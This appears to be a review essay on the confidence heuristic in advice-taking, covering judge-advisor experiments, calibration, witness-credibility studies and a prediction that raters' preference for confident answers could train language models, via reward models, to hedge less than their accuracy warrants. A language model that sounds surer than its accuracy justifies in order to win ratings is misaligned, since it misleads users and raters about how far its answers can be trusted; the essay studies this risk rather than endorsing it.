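# The confidence heuristic in advice-taking and what it predicts for hedged AI answers

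## How advice-taking and calibration are measured

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that an advisor who sounds more sure knows more and is more often right. Psychologists have studied it mainly in people who take advice from other people. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because companies train language models (programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in prose) partly on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare the models' answers. Raters who trust advisors who sound sure might mark down an answer that honestly admits doubt. If they do, training on their judgments will push a model towards sounding surer than its accuracy warrants. Testing this requires a measure of how far advice moves people and a way to tell warranted confidence from unwarranted confidence.

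### The judge–advisor system

Most experiments on advice use the judge–advisor system, in which the participant is the "judge". The judge first answers a question alone, typically with a number, such as the distance between two cities or the year the Suez Canal opened. The judge then sees an advisor's answer to the same question and gives a second answer, which may repeat the first or move towards the advice. Some experiments pay participants for accurate answers.

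The advisor can be another participant, an invented person or a piece of software. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that researchers have more recently used the method with advice from AI. The judge and advisor rarely meet. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 samples of participants, 111 of which received the advice through a computer. This is an artificial way to study advice between friends, but it is fairly close to how people read a chatbot's answer.

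The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge first estimates a distance at 150 km, the advisor says 170 km, and the judge settles on 165 km. The judge moved 15 of the 20 km between the two estimates, so the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright.

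When the advice equals the judge's first answer, the distance between them is zero, and the formula can't distinguish a judge who stood firm from one who agreed. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, dropped the 2.33% of answers where this happened. Some judges also move away from the advice. Researchers usually record such a move as 0, which biases the results towards finding that people take advice, as Bailey and colleagues point out.

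The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice between those three responses, and only a judge who compromises has a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight of ten judges is 0.4 if each moves 40% of the way to the advisor's answer, but also if six keep their first answer and four adopt the advisor's.

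### How much weight advice deserves, and how much it gets

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out the best weight for a simple case. They assumed that the judge and the advisor make independent errors and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The best weight then depends only on the two error variances (the average squared error of each):

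best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, a plain average, which halves the error variance. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. So the judge who moved from 150 to 165 km was right to do so only if the advisor's error variance was a third of the judge's.

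People usually give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues pooled data from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, though there were signs that including missing studies would lower the figure. Himmelstein and Budescu put the common range at 0.2 to 0.3. The weight also depended on how the experimenters described the advisor. Judges gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the description suggested it would be poor, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested the advice would be good.

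Whether an average weight of 0.39 is a serious mistake depends on how individual weights are distributed. On Bednarik and Schultze's assumptions, a judge who gives equally good advice a weight of exactly 0.39 ends up with about 52% of the original error variance, close to the 50% that a plain average would achieve. But if 39% of judges adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it, accuracy doesn't improve on average, because each judge ends up with one person's answer and no errors cancel out.

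Researchers have proposed several reasons why people discount advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two: people stay too close to the first number they thought of, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. People may also underrate the advisor. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants estimated the direction of a cloud of moving dots, then saw the estimate of one of seven artificial advisors. On average, they thought the advisors were right 56% of the time and that they themselves were right 55% of the time, yet they gave the advice a weight of only 0.36. A second group, who learned the true accuracy figures before they started, gave it a weight of 0.35. So underrating the advisor cannot be the main cause, at least in this task. Discounting reduced accuracy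 most when the advice was best. When the advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, the first group's final answers were right 12 percentage points less often than if they had made the best use of the same information.

Not everyone regards this reluctance to take advice as an error. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* grants that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that outside the laboratory, too much trust can turn out very badly. That may well explain why people are cautious, but it doesn't show what an advisor's confidence adds. The pooled average doesn't show this either, because Bailey and colleagues found too few studies with usable data on the advisor's confidence.

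### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how sure a source says it is, accuracy is how often it is right, and calibration is how closely the two match. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Before seeing any advice, participants in Zonca and colleagues' first group put their chance of being right at 69% on average, but they were right 46% of the time. They were overconfident by 23 points, even though they saw the correct direction after every trial.

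A person's confidence can also be a poor guide to how they compare with others. In the first experiment in *They don't Know Better than I do* (Yonah and Kessler, 2021), 106 participants practised a similar dot task and then chose, for a bonus, between watching the dots themselves and seeing how 20 other people had answered. Two thirds chose to watch. During practice, they had been much more confident than the others (72% against 55%) but no more accurate (69% in both groups). The majority answer of the 20 would have been right about 91% of the time.

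Good calibration on average is not enough to make confidence useful. A source that says "I'm 60% sure" before every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. It lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which Zonca and colleagues define as the correlation, across answers, between how sure a source is and whether it is right.

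The first experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) isolates this property. Forty-six volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard a recorded voice from one of four advisors. Every advisor sounded sure half the time, but they differed in how often they were right and in whether they were right more often when they sounded sure. The table shows ten answers from each advisor.

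| Advisor | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confidence informative | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Accurate, confidence uninformative | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Less accurate, confidence informative | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Less accurate, confidence uninformative | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The most useful advisor in the table is the less accurate one with informative confidence, even though she is right only six times in ten. She is always right when she sounds sure and nearly always wrong when she does not. Since there are only two boxes, a listener who follows her when she sounds sure and picks the other box when she sounds unsure will be right nine times in ten. A listener who went only by accuracy would instead prefer the two advisors who are right eight times in ten, and one who went only by how often an advisor sounded sure could not tell the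 four apart.

The paper uses "calibrated" loosely to describe the two advisors whose confidence is informative. Calibration in the strict sense can be measured only when advisors express their confidence as a number that can be compared with their record, rather than in words such as "I'm sure".

### Rating an advisor and following one

Experimenters can ask judges how credible they find an advisor, or they can observe how judges use the advice. The dot-box experiment used both methods. Participants rated each advisor's accuracy and trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 50 after every second block of trials. Influence was measured by the shift in participants' stated confidence after hearing the advice, because a choice between left and right has no numerical distance between the judge's answer and the advisor's. Overall, participants gave higher ratings to accurate advisors and to those whose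 confidence was informative, and these advisors also influenced them more. Half of the participants received no accuracy feedback, meaning they were not told after the advice whether an answer was right. In that half, the differences in influence were clear, but the differences in ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

In other studies, people's ratings of an advisor differ more clearly from their use of the advice. Zonca and colleagues' participants rated their advisors as highly as themselves but gave them well under half of the weight. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) had animated, computer-generated faces advise 199 participants on another moving-dots task. The faces were of types that people rate as trustworthy or untrustworthy, but participants did not side with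 the trustworthy ones any more often. The researchers did not collect ratings of the faces in this experiment, so the contrast may have been weaker than they intended. Because ratings and influence can differ, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) examine both an advisor's credibility and persuasiveness in *Cheap talk and credibility*.

The difference between rating advice and using it matters for AI because someone who compares two answers from a language model usually has no first answer of their own to revise. If hedged advice moves people less in a judge–advisor experiment, that is only indirect evidence that raters will score it lower. A low score also doesn't prove that a user with a real decision to make would ignore the answer.

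### Ways of expressing uncertainty

An advisor who thinks two cities are about 170 km apart, but is not certain, can give a probability, such as "There is a 70% chance that it's more than 160 km," or a range, such as "between 150 and 190 km." The advisor can also use a hedge, which expresses uncertainty in words rather than numbers, as in "I'm not sure, but it's about 170 km." The opposite of a hedge is a strengthener, such as "I'm certain that it's 170 km." A plain answer, such as "It's 170 km," has neither.

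Researchers can directly check the calibration of confidence stated as a number. Ranges that an advisor gives with 90% confidence should contain the true value nine times in ten, and a proper scoring rule can grade stated probabilities so that advisors get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Researchers have to convert a hedge such as "I'm not sure" to a number before they can check it in these ways.

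Experiments often leave out a plain answer, such as "It was on the left", which is needed as a point of comparison. In the dot-box experiment, advisors said either "I think it was on the left" or "I'm sure it was on the left!", and the second kind of advice had more influence. That contrast alone doesn't show whether the hedge reduced the advisor's influence, the strengthener increased it, or both.

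### From raters' choices to a reward

A rater typically sees one question with two answers from a language model and picks the better answer. People cannot judge every answer that training produces, so engineers use a large collection of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores answers in the raters' place. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Engineers adjust the program until its numbers fit the raters' choices, commonly with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

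probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A hedge penalty is the drop in rating or reward when the same answer comes with a hedge. For example, suppose raters compare plain and hedged versions of the same answer and pick the plain one 60% of the time. The rewards that fit these choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), so the hedge penalty is about 0.41.

The language model then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and the size of that penalty determines how much a small preference grows. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of drift (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the plain version over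 the hedged one by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 60. No one compares the answers with the truth during this procedure, except to the extent that the raters did when they made their choices.

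## The view that people follow the more confident advisor

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in a purely theoretical paper, *The confidence heuristic* (1995). They considered people who want the same outcome but know different amounts about how to reach it. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate this with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both would be happiest at the better restaurant, and the worst outcome for both is to disagree and miss the meal. Ava will probably state her preference more confidently than Ben, and it makes sense for him to follow her even if she never mentions her sister.

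The theory assumes that speakers sound confident in proportion to the quality of their information, which Thomas and McFadyen took to be a social norm, and that listeners find confident-sounding speakers more persuasive. If both assumptions hold, two people can settle on the better-supported option just by comparing how sure they sound. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that this reliably leads to the best joint decision, as long as the two have a common interest. The argument doesn't extend to a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not the promise is true.

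### A choice between two financial advisors

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the same term without knowing of the earlier paper. They tested a proposal by Yates and colleagues (1996) that people prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme advisor was overconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the results justified.

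In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme advisor. Stone's university announced that two thirds of participants would rather hire that advisor (Wake Forest University, 2001). In *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this literature, Wesson (2005) puts the share at 74% and notes that participants received feedback on the advisors' judgments.

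In the second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the advisors were. In the third, students also credited the more confident advisor with more correct calls than the record justified. A call was correct if the advisor gave a stock more than a 50% chance of rising and it rose, or less than 50% and it fell. Students' impressions of the advisors' knowledge and correct calls were both related to which advisor they preferred.

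An invented example shows why the preference is a mistake. Suppose each advisor makes the correct call on 18 of 24 stocks. The moderate one always gives their predicted outcome a 75% chance, and the extreme one always gives it 95%. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The moderate advisor scores (18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²)/24 = 0.19, and the extreme one scores (18 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95²)/24 = 0.23. The extreme advisor's probabilities are worse, but someone who wrongly remembers that advisor making 20 correct calls will not notice.

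Price and Stone also presented a quantitative model that includes the confidence heuristic as an assumption and captures the basic pattern of their results. The heuristic helps explain how an overconfident advisor can win over people who have seen the outcomes, because confidence affects how they interpret the advisor's record as well as what they expect from it.

However, the students had nothing at stake, and working out calibration from a list of probabilities takes effort. Sah and colleagues found that people rely on the confidence heuristic when accuracy feedback is missing or costly. In Tenney and colleagues' witness studies, though, confident witnesses lost credibility once an error was revealed.

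### Pairs with a shared payoff

Price and Stone asked students to judge advisors whose confidence levels were made up for the experiment. This tested whether confidence persuades, but not whether better information makes people more confident. Pulford and colleagues tested both in three experiments with pairs of students who could talk before choosing.

In the first experiment, 28 pairs tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each member had a composite picture, the kind police make from a witness's description, and couldn't see the other's. On the critical trials, one member had a good likeness and the other had a picture that didn't strongly resemble anyone. They could talk for up to two minutes and then chose separately. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

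The faces prompted long discussions of ears and eyebrows, so the researchers switched to a simpler task for the other two experiments. Participants worked in pairs to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One member saw a third shape that was clearly closer to one of the two, and the other saw one that was midway between them. The table shows how confident participants were after the discussion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often the pair settled on the answer favoured by the member with strong or weak evidence.

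| Experiment | Participants | Confidence: strong evidence | Confidence: weak evidence | Strong-evidence member prevailed | Weak-evidence member prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56 | 70 | 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes | 82 | 84 | 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by text | 78 | 82 | 71 | 85% | 10% |

The faces experiment gives the clearest sign of persuasion. In a pilot study, people who saw the weak pictures and had no partner chose the right face only 7% of the time. After talking to a partner with a good likeness, participants chose it 60% of the time. People with the good likeness were slightly less accurate after the discussion (66%) than alone (73%).

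The shapes results look stronger than they are, because people choosing between two options often agree by chance. In the pilot study, people working alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. If the two people in a pair never spoke, both would therefore be right about 48% of the time (0.905 × 0.53). The rise from 48% to 86% is still large.

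On the same figures, each member would have earned an average of about 20p per trial if both had relied on their own evidence, and about 38p if the member with weak evidence had always followed the other. But they would have earned about 31p each even if the better-informed member had always followed the worse-informed one, so more than half of the gain came from agreeing. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers doesn't usually share a payoff with the chatbot in this way.

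Half of the pairs in the third experiment talked face to face, and the other half typed messages in separate rooms. The researchers expected the typed conversations to work less well, because they carry no tone of voice or facial expression, but found no significant difference. This matters for AI because chatbot users often have only text to judge by.

It is less clear that confidence itself persuaded people. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence, not how sure people sounded, and stronger evidence can also give someone better arguments. In the typed conversations, pairs rarely discussed their confidence. Usually, the member with strong evidence suggested an answer first. Across both channels, members with strong evidence did so on 73% of trials, and members who more often suggested answers first were more persuasive even when their evidence was weak. Speed may well signal confidence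 between people, but readers can't use it the same way with a chatbot that answers every question within seconds.

### When confidence arises naturally

In several earlier studies, participants' confidence came from what they happened to know. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) found that judges who received conflicting advice tended to choose the more confident advisor's answer. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that judges also trusted more confident advisors more. The researchers considered judges wise to follow the most confident advisor, because that advisor's advice was better. Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) tested five factors and found that only confidence predicted whether judges used the advice.

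Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) separated the influence of confidence from that of accuracy in an experiment where people answered questions alone and then in groups. Wesson reports that pairs adopted the more confident member's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Groups of five adopted the most confident member's answer 85% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. People were therefore not following confidence alone, since they adopted the confident member's answer more often when it was right, but most pairs still adopted it when it was wrong.

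Advisors can also do harm by understating their confidence. Paese and Kinnaly (1993) gave participants advice from sources whose stated confidence was too high, too low or about right. When an accurate source understated its confidence, participants moved towards its answers less often, and their accuracy improved less than with a well-calibrated source.

Most of these studies expressed confidence as a number. In nine experiments, Wesson used everyday phrases instead and again found that people took a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy, knowledge and competence. People relied more on the speaker's confidence when they were less confident themselves, but they liked speakers less if they sounded too confident.

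### Why following confidence can be reasonable

A simple calculation shows what a listener can learn from an advisor's confidence alone. Suppose half of all advisors are informed and the other half are guessing. Informed advisors sound sure 80% of the time and guessers 30% of the time. Out of 200 advisors, 80 of the 100 informed ones and 30 of the 100 guessers will sound sure, so 80 of the 110 who sound sure are informed. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

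probability of being informed, given that the advisor sounds sure = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

By the same reasoning, the probability that an advisor who sounds unsure is informed is only 20/90, or 0.22. If informed advisors answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and guessers answer 50% correctly, then advisors who sound sure are right 79% of the time and those who sound unsure are right 59% of the time. So a listener who can't check the answers has good reason to prefer an advisor who sounds sure.

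This signal is useful only while guessers sound sure less often than informed advisors do. If guessers start to sound sure 60% of the time, the probability that a sure advisor is informed falls to 0.57. If everyone always sounds sure, it falls to 0.5, the same as before the advisor spoke. A listener who doesn't adjust will trust sure advisors too much.

People who are guessing have a reason to sound confident whenever they benefit from being believed, which is why Thomas and McFadyen limited their argument to people with common interests. They recognised that a speaker could exploit the norm by arguing confidently from poor information. They expected such a speaker to eventually lose their reputation, but that can happen only if listeners discover the errors.

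Advisors also differ in how readily they say they are sure. Zonca and colleagues therefore hold that a rational listener should adjust for how confident each advisor usually sounds. If two advisors are about equally accurate, their average confidence shouldn't affect how much influence each has. Someone who says "90%" about everything and is right 70% of the time deserves no more weight than someone who says "70%" and is right just as often.

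*Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) tested whether people correct for advisers' overconfidence or underconfidence. Sixty participants watched pairs of fictitious players guess which of two pictures showed an alien and state how sure they were. Participants saw 120 guesses from each pair, with the right answer after each one. They then placed 60 bets based on the players' conflicting answers and stated confidence, without seeing the pictures. In the key comparisons, both players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident.

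The researchers predicted that participants would correct for each player's habits and bet on the one who was more likely to be right, but the results did not support this. More confident players had more influence only when they were also well calibrated, so participants did not simply take confidence at face value either. The confidence heuristic therefore seems to describe people better when they know little about an advisor's record than when they have just watched the advisor answer 120 questions.

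### When moderate confidence looks more expert

Some people take high confidence as a bad sign even before they know whether the advisor is right. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer, to measure how reflective participants were. Less reflective participants took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective ones tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and considered a moderately confident forecaster more expert. This held both when participants evaluated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, in areas that included financial advice, product performance and sports.

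Reflective participants were probably considering how much anyone could know about the question. A forecaster who is 95% sure who will win a close match may not understand how unpredictable such a match is. This would explain why reflection made no difference when the context suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. It also suggests that the reversal will be weaker for questions with a settled answer, such as the year a canal opened, than for forecasts.

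Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking (which is different from being reflective), were more drawn to the overconfident advisor. So the heuristic doesn't seem to affect only people who dislike thinking.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next, and that this could hold even when their average confidence was lower. People may take the variation as a sign that the forecaster can tell easy questions from hard ones. But they can see variation only across several predictions, so it won't help a hedged answer that a rater sees on its own.

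People's general beliefs about confidence fit the heuristic. In *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge*, members of the public described high confidence positively and overconfidence negatively. But people need to know how accurate someone is to tell the two apart. Members of the public made little distinction between low confidence and underconfidence and viewed both negatively, so an unsure advisor may make a poor impression whether or not the doubt is justified.

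### The prediction for AI answers

If raters treat a language model like a human advisor they know little about, they should score answers with a strengthener higher than plain answers, and plain answers higher than hedged ones. The hedge penalty would then be positive.

The evidence supports the general direction of this ranking better than the exact position of the plain answer, because most of the experiments didn't include one. In Pulford and colleagues' typed conversations, participants often just named a shape, and their partners went along. This suggests that a plain answer may already sound fairly sure, in which case a hedge would reduce its influence more than a strengthener would increase it.

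The penalty for hedging should be largest when raters don't know the answer themselves, since Wesson found that people rely more on a speaker's confidence when they are unsure. It should be smaller when the answer gives reasons they can assess. Pulford and colleagues concluded that confidence mattered less in the faces task because participants had more to discuss, although that task was also harder.

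The Bayesian argument can justify penalizing a hedge when a rater scores a single answer or compares two answers that make different claims. When a rater sees the same claim with and without a hedge, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the argument doesn't apply. Raters who still prefer the plain version may be applying the heuristic out of habit, or may dislike the hedge for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

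## The view that people judge calibration and punish exposed overconfidence

Thomas and McFadyen expected speakers who argued confidently from poor information to lose their reputation eventually. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested, mostly with invented courtroom witnesses, what happens when listeners learn that a confident source was wrong. They argue that people follow a confident source only while they know nothing about its record. Once people can compare the source's confidence with its accuracy, they judge it by its calibration, and a source that was sure and wrong loses more credibility than one that was unsure and wrong.

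### Witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie reported two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made an error, claiming that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007) reports that students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony didn't contain the error, and less credible when it did.

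The students were as likely to give a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness was uncertain and made the error as when the witness was confident and made no error. But with only about 12 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

In the second experiment, 103 participants all judged the same two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and found the uncertain witness more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, so participants were using it to judge how far to trust each witness in general.

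Neither confidence nor accuracy alone can explain this reversal, because the confident witness would have stayed ahead if only confidence mattered, and both witnesses had made a mistake. The researchers concluded that people infer how well a source's confidence matches its knowledge.

### The presumption of calibration

People rarely know how well calibrated a stranger is. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, proposed that people assume confidence is a valid sign of being right until they get evidence about the source's calibration. Tenney's doctoral thesis, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (2011), calls this assumption the presumption of calibration. The 2008 paper tested the proposal in two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, and again neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom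 participants believed.

The presumption of calibration and the confidence heuristic both explain why people initially trust confident sources more. But under the presumption of calibration, listeners trust confidence because they assume it tracks accuracy, so they have no reason to keep following a source that has just shown poor calibration.

*Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how listeners judge a source. In the model, listeners can't see how well the source judges its own knowledge, so they infer this from how sure the source was and whether it was right.

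Suppose 80% of witnesses have good self-knowledge. They are right 95% of the time when they sound sure and 50% of the time when they sound unsure. The other 20% have poor self-knowledge and are right 60% of the time, however they sound. A listener who knows nothing else about a witness should expect a confident claim to be right 88% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6). If the witness makes a confident claim that turns out to be wrong, Bayes' rule gives:

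probability of good self-knowledge = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

The listener should now expect the witness's next confident claim to be right only 72% of the time. If the witness had sounded unsure about the wrong claim, the probability that the witness has good self-knowledge would have risen from 0.80 to 0.83, and the listener should expect the next confident claim to be right 89% of the time. So a source can gain credibility from a wrong claim if it expressed doubt about that claim.

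Tenney's thesis extended the idea from witnesses to interviews. One of its experiments found that observers valued self-knowledge as well as modesty, so people may not prefer the uncertain witness merely for seeming humble. In related work by Tenney and Spellman (2011), people initially preferred overconfident job applicants to more modest ones. After learning that the overconfident applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, people passed them over for the modest applicants, who were no more skilled.

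### Confidence that the evidence justifies

A source can be confident for good reasons and still be wrong. In the second 2008 experiment, the confident witness regained the lost credibility once participants learned that the mistake was understandable. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated this experiment online and added the opposite case, a confident witness who was right by luck.

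Their participants read two witnesses' accounts of a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. One witness was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but not about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which account they believed, first after reading the accounts, again after learning whether the witnesses had identified the right passenger, and again after learning how good the witnesses' evidence was.

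One group of 108 participants first learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man, then that the real passenger's identical twin was also a friend of the driver. Another 109 first learned that both had identified the right man, then that security footage showed his back was turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of unconfident witness | Share believing the confident witness |
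|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: accounts only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Group 1: both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| Group 1: both had strong evidence | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Group 2: accounts only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Group 2: both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Group 2: both had weak evidence | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The mistake lowered the confident witness's rating by 1.71 points, while the unconfident witness's rating rose by 0.31. The story about the twin then reversed most of the drop, though the confident witness's final rating was still slightly below the first one. The 2008 experiment had found no such lasting drop.

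A confident witness who was right but had no good evidence ended with a rating of 3.43, below the 4.07 of a confident witness who was wrong but had a good reason for the claim. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that listeners care more about whether confidence was justified than about whether the claim proved true. That conclusion may be too strong, because participants always heard about the evidence last and may have given it extra weight as a result. Pozzi and Mazzarella also note that accuracy and evidence are especially prominent in a courtroom.

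Participants did not punish underconfidence. When the unconfident witness turned out to be right, the rating hardly changed (4.03 before and 4.10 after). Pozzi and Mazzarella explain this in terms of commitment. A speaker who sounds sure invites others to rely on the claim and stakes their reputation on it. Listeners have less to hold against a speaker who sounds unsure, because that speaker has made no such commitment.

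Listeners can sometimes spot unjustified confidence without learning the right answer. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2016) found that people are more likely to believe a confident speaker when the answer is something someone could know, and a cautious speaker when no one could know it. For example, listeners can doubt anyone who claims to know exactly how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. A chatbot user can make the same judgment about a confident answer to an unanswerable question. To judge confidence on most factual questions, though, the user needs to know what the answer is based on, and a short answer may not show that.

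### The effort of judging calibration

To judge calibration, a listener has to remember what a source claimed and how sure it sounded, and compare both with the truth. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, tested whether children can do this. In four experiments, adults and children aged five and six used a source's confidence and accuracy to judge its credibility. Only the adults also used calibration, giving less credit to sources that showed poor calibration.

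The researchers suspected that the mental effort was too much for the children. When they gave adults a second task to do while judging the sources, the adults became worse at using information about calibration.

More recent evidence supports the finding for adults. In five studies by Gelpí and colleagues, sources recommended one of two blocks, with varying certainty, as the one that made a machine play music. Participants then saw evidence that the other block worked better. Adults' choices best fitted a version of the model that included both past accuracy and calibration. Four-year-olds' choices fitted a version that included accuracy but not calibration, and three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy.

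The age at which children start to use calibration is less settled. As Gelpí and colleagues note, Kushnir and Koenig (2017) found that four-year-olds accepted information from a source who had earlier admitted not knowing something, but not from one who had been confidently wrong.

These results suggest that people who rate AI answers quickly may not give credit for a justified hedge. A hurried rater might notice that an answer is wrong and that it sounds confident, but not connect the two. Such a rater would mark down a wrong answer about equally with or without a hedge, and might still favor answers that sound confident. Hedging would then do little to improve a model's ratings, even when raters caught its mistakes.

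However, a second task differs from time pressure. A rater also has the answer on the screen and doesn't have to remember how sure it sounded, which should make the comparison easier. Judging calibration is harder when the evidence is spread over many answers. This may be why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident advisor, while participants in the witness experiments, who only had to notice one mistake, turned against the confident witness.

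### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident people could keep their status advantage even after others saw how they had performed. In three studies, they either measured naturally occurring overconfidence in groups or manipulated how confident someone seemed through tone of voice and posture. Confident people initially gained higher status. After receiving clear information about how well these people had done, others still did not give overconfident people lower status than those who had judged themselves accurately.

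Status differs from credibility, since a group can respect someone without believing everything they say. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, including Anderson and Moore, later offered another explanation in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019). They proposed that people punish overconfidence expressed in words, but often not overconfidence that shows only in someone's manner. The witnesses had said how sure they were, whereas people in Kennedy and colleagues' studies had mostly shown their confidence through their behaviour.

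In the first experiment, 444 participants chose one of two candidates as a partner for a test in which they guessed emotions from photographs of faces. Each participant's score would be averaged with the partner's, and a higher average gave the participant a better chance of winning $50. Both candidates had completed a practice round, and half of the participants read what the candidates said about it. One candidate was confident of having done better than the vast majority, and the other expected to have scored below average.

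The other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked about topics such as where they were from. One candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the second leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round. The table shows how much participants wanted to work with each candidate, on a scale from 1 to 6.

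| How candidates showed their confidence | Candidate | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words | Confident | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| In words | Cautious | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| In manner | Confident | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| In manner | Cautious | 3.07 | 2.45 |

The share of participants choosing the confident candidate fell from 68% to 40% among those who had read the candidates' statements, but hardly changed among those who had watched the videos (from 69% to 67%).

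The confident candidate received nearly the same rating in both conditions. The cautious candidate lost no rating points after predicting the poor score in words, but lost 0.62 points after merely seeming timid. A repeat with female candidates and 311 participants produced much the same pattern.

How the confident candidate expressed confidence mattered more in a laboratory experiment with 256 students. Those in the manner condition met the candidates in person, and everyone learned that both candidates' scores were average. The confident candidate's rating then fell by 0.89 points if they had stated their confidence, but by only 0.41 if they had shown it through their manner. An explicit statement can therefore hurt an overconfident person, but it can also protect a cautious one, and in the two online experiments this protection accounted for most of the difference.

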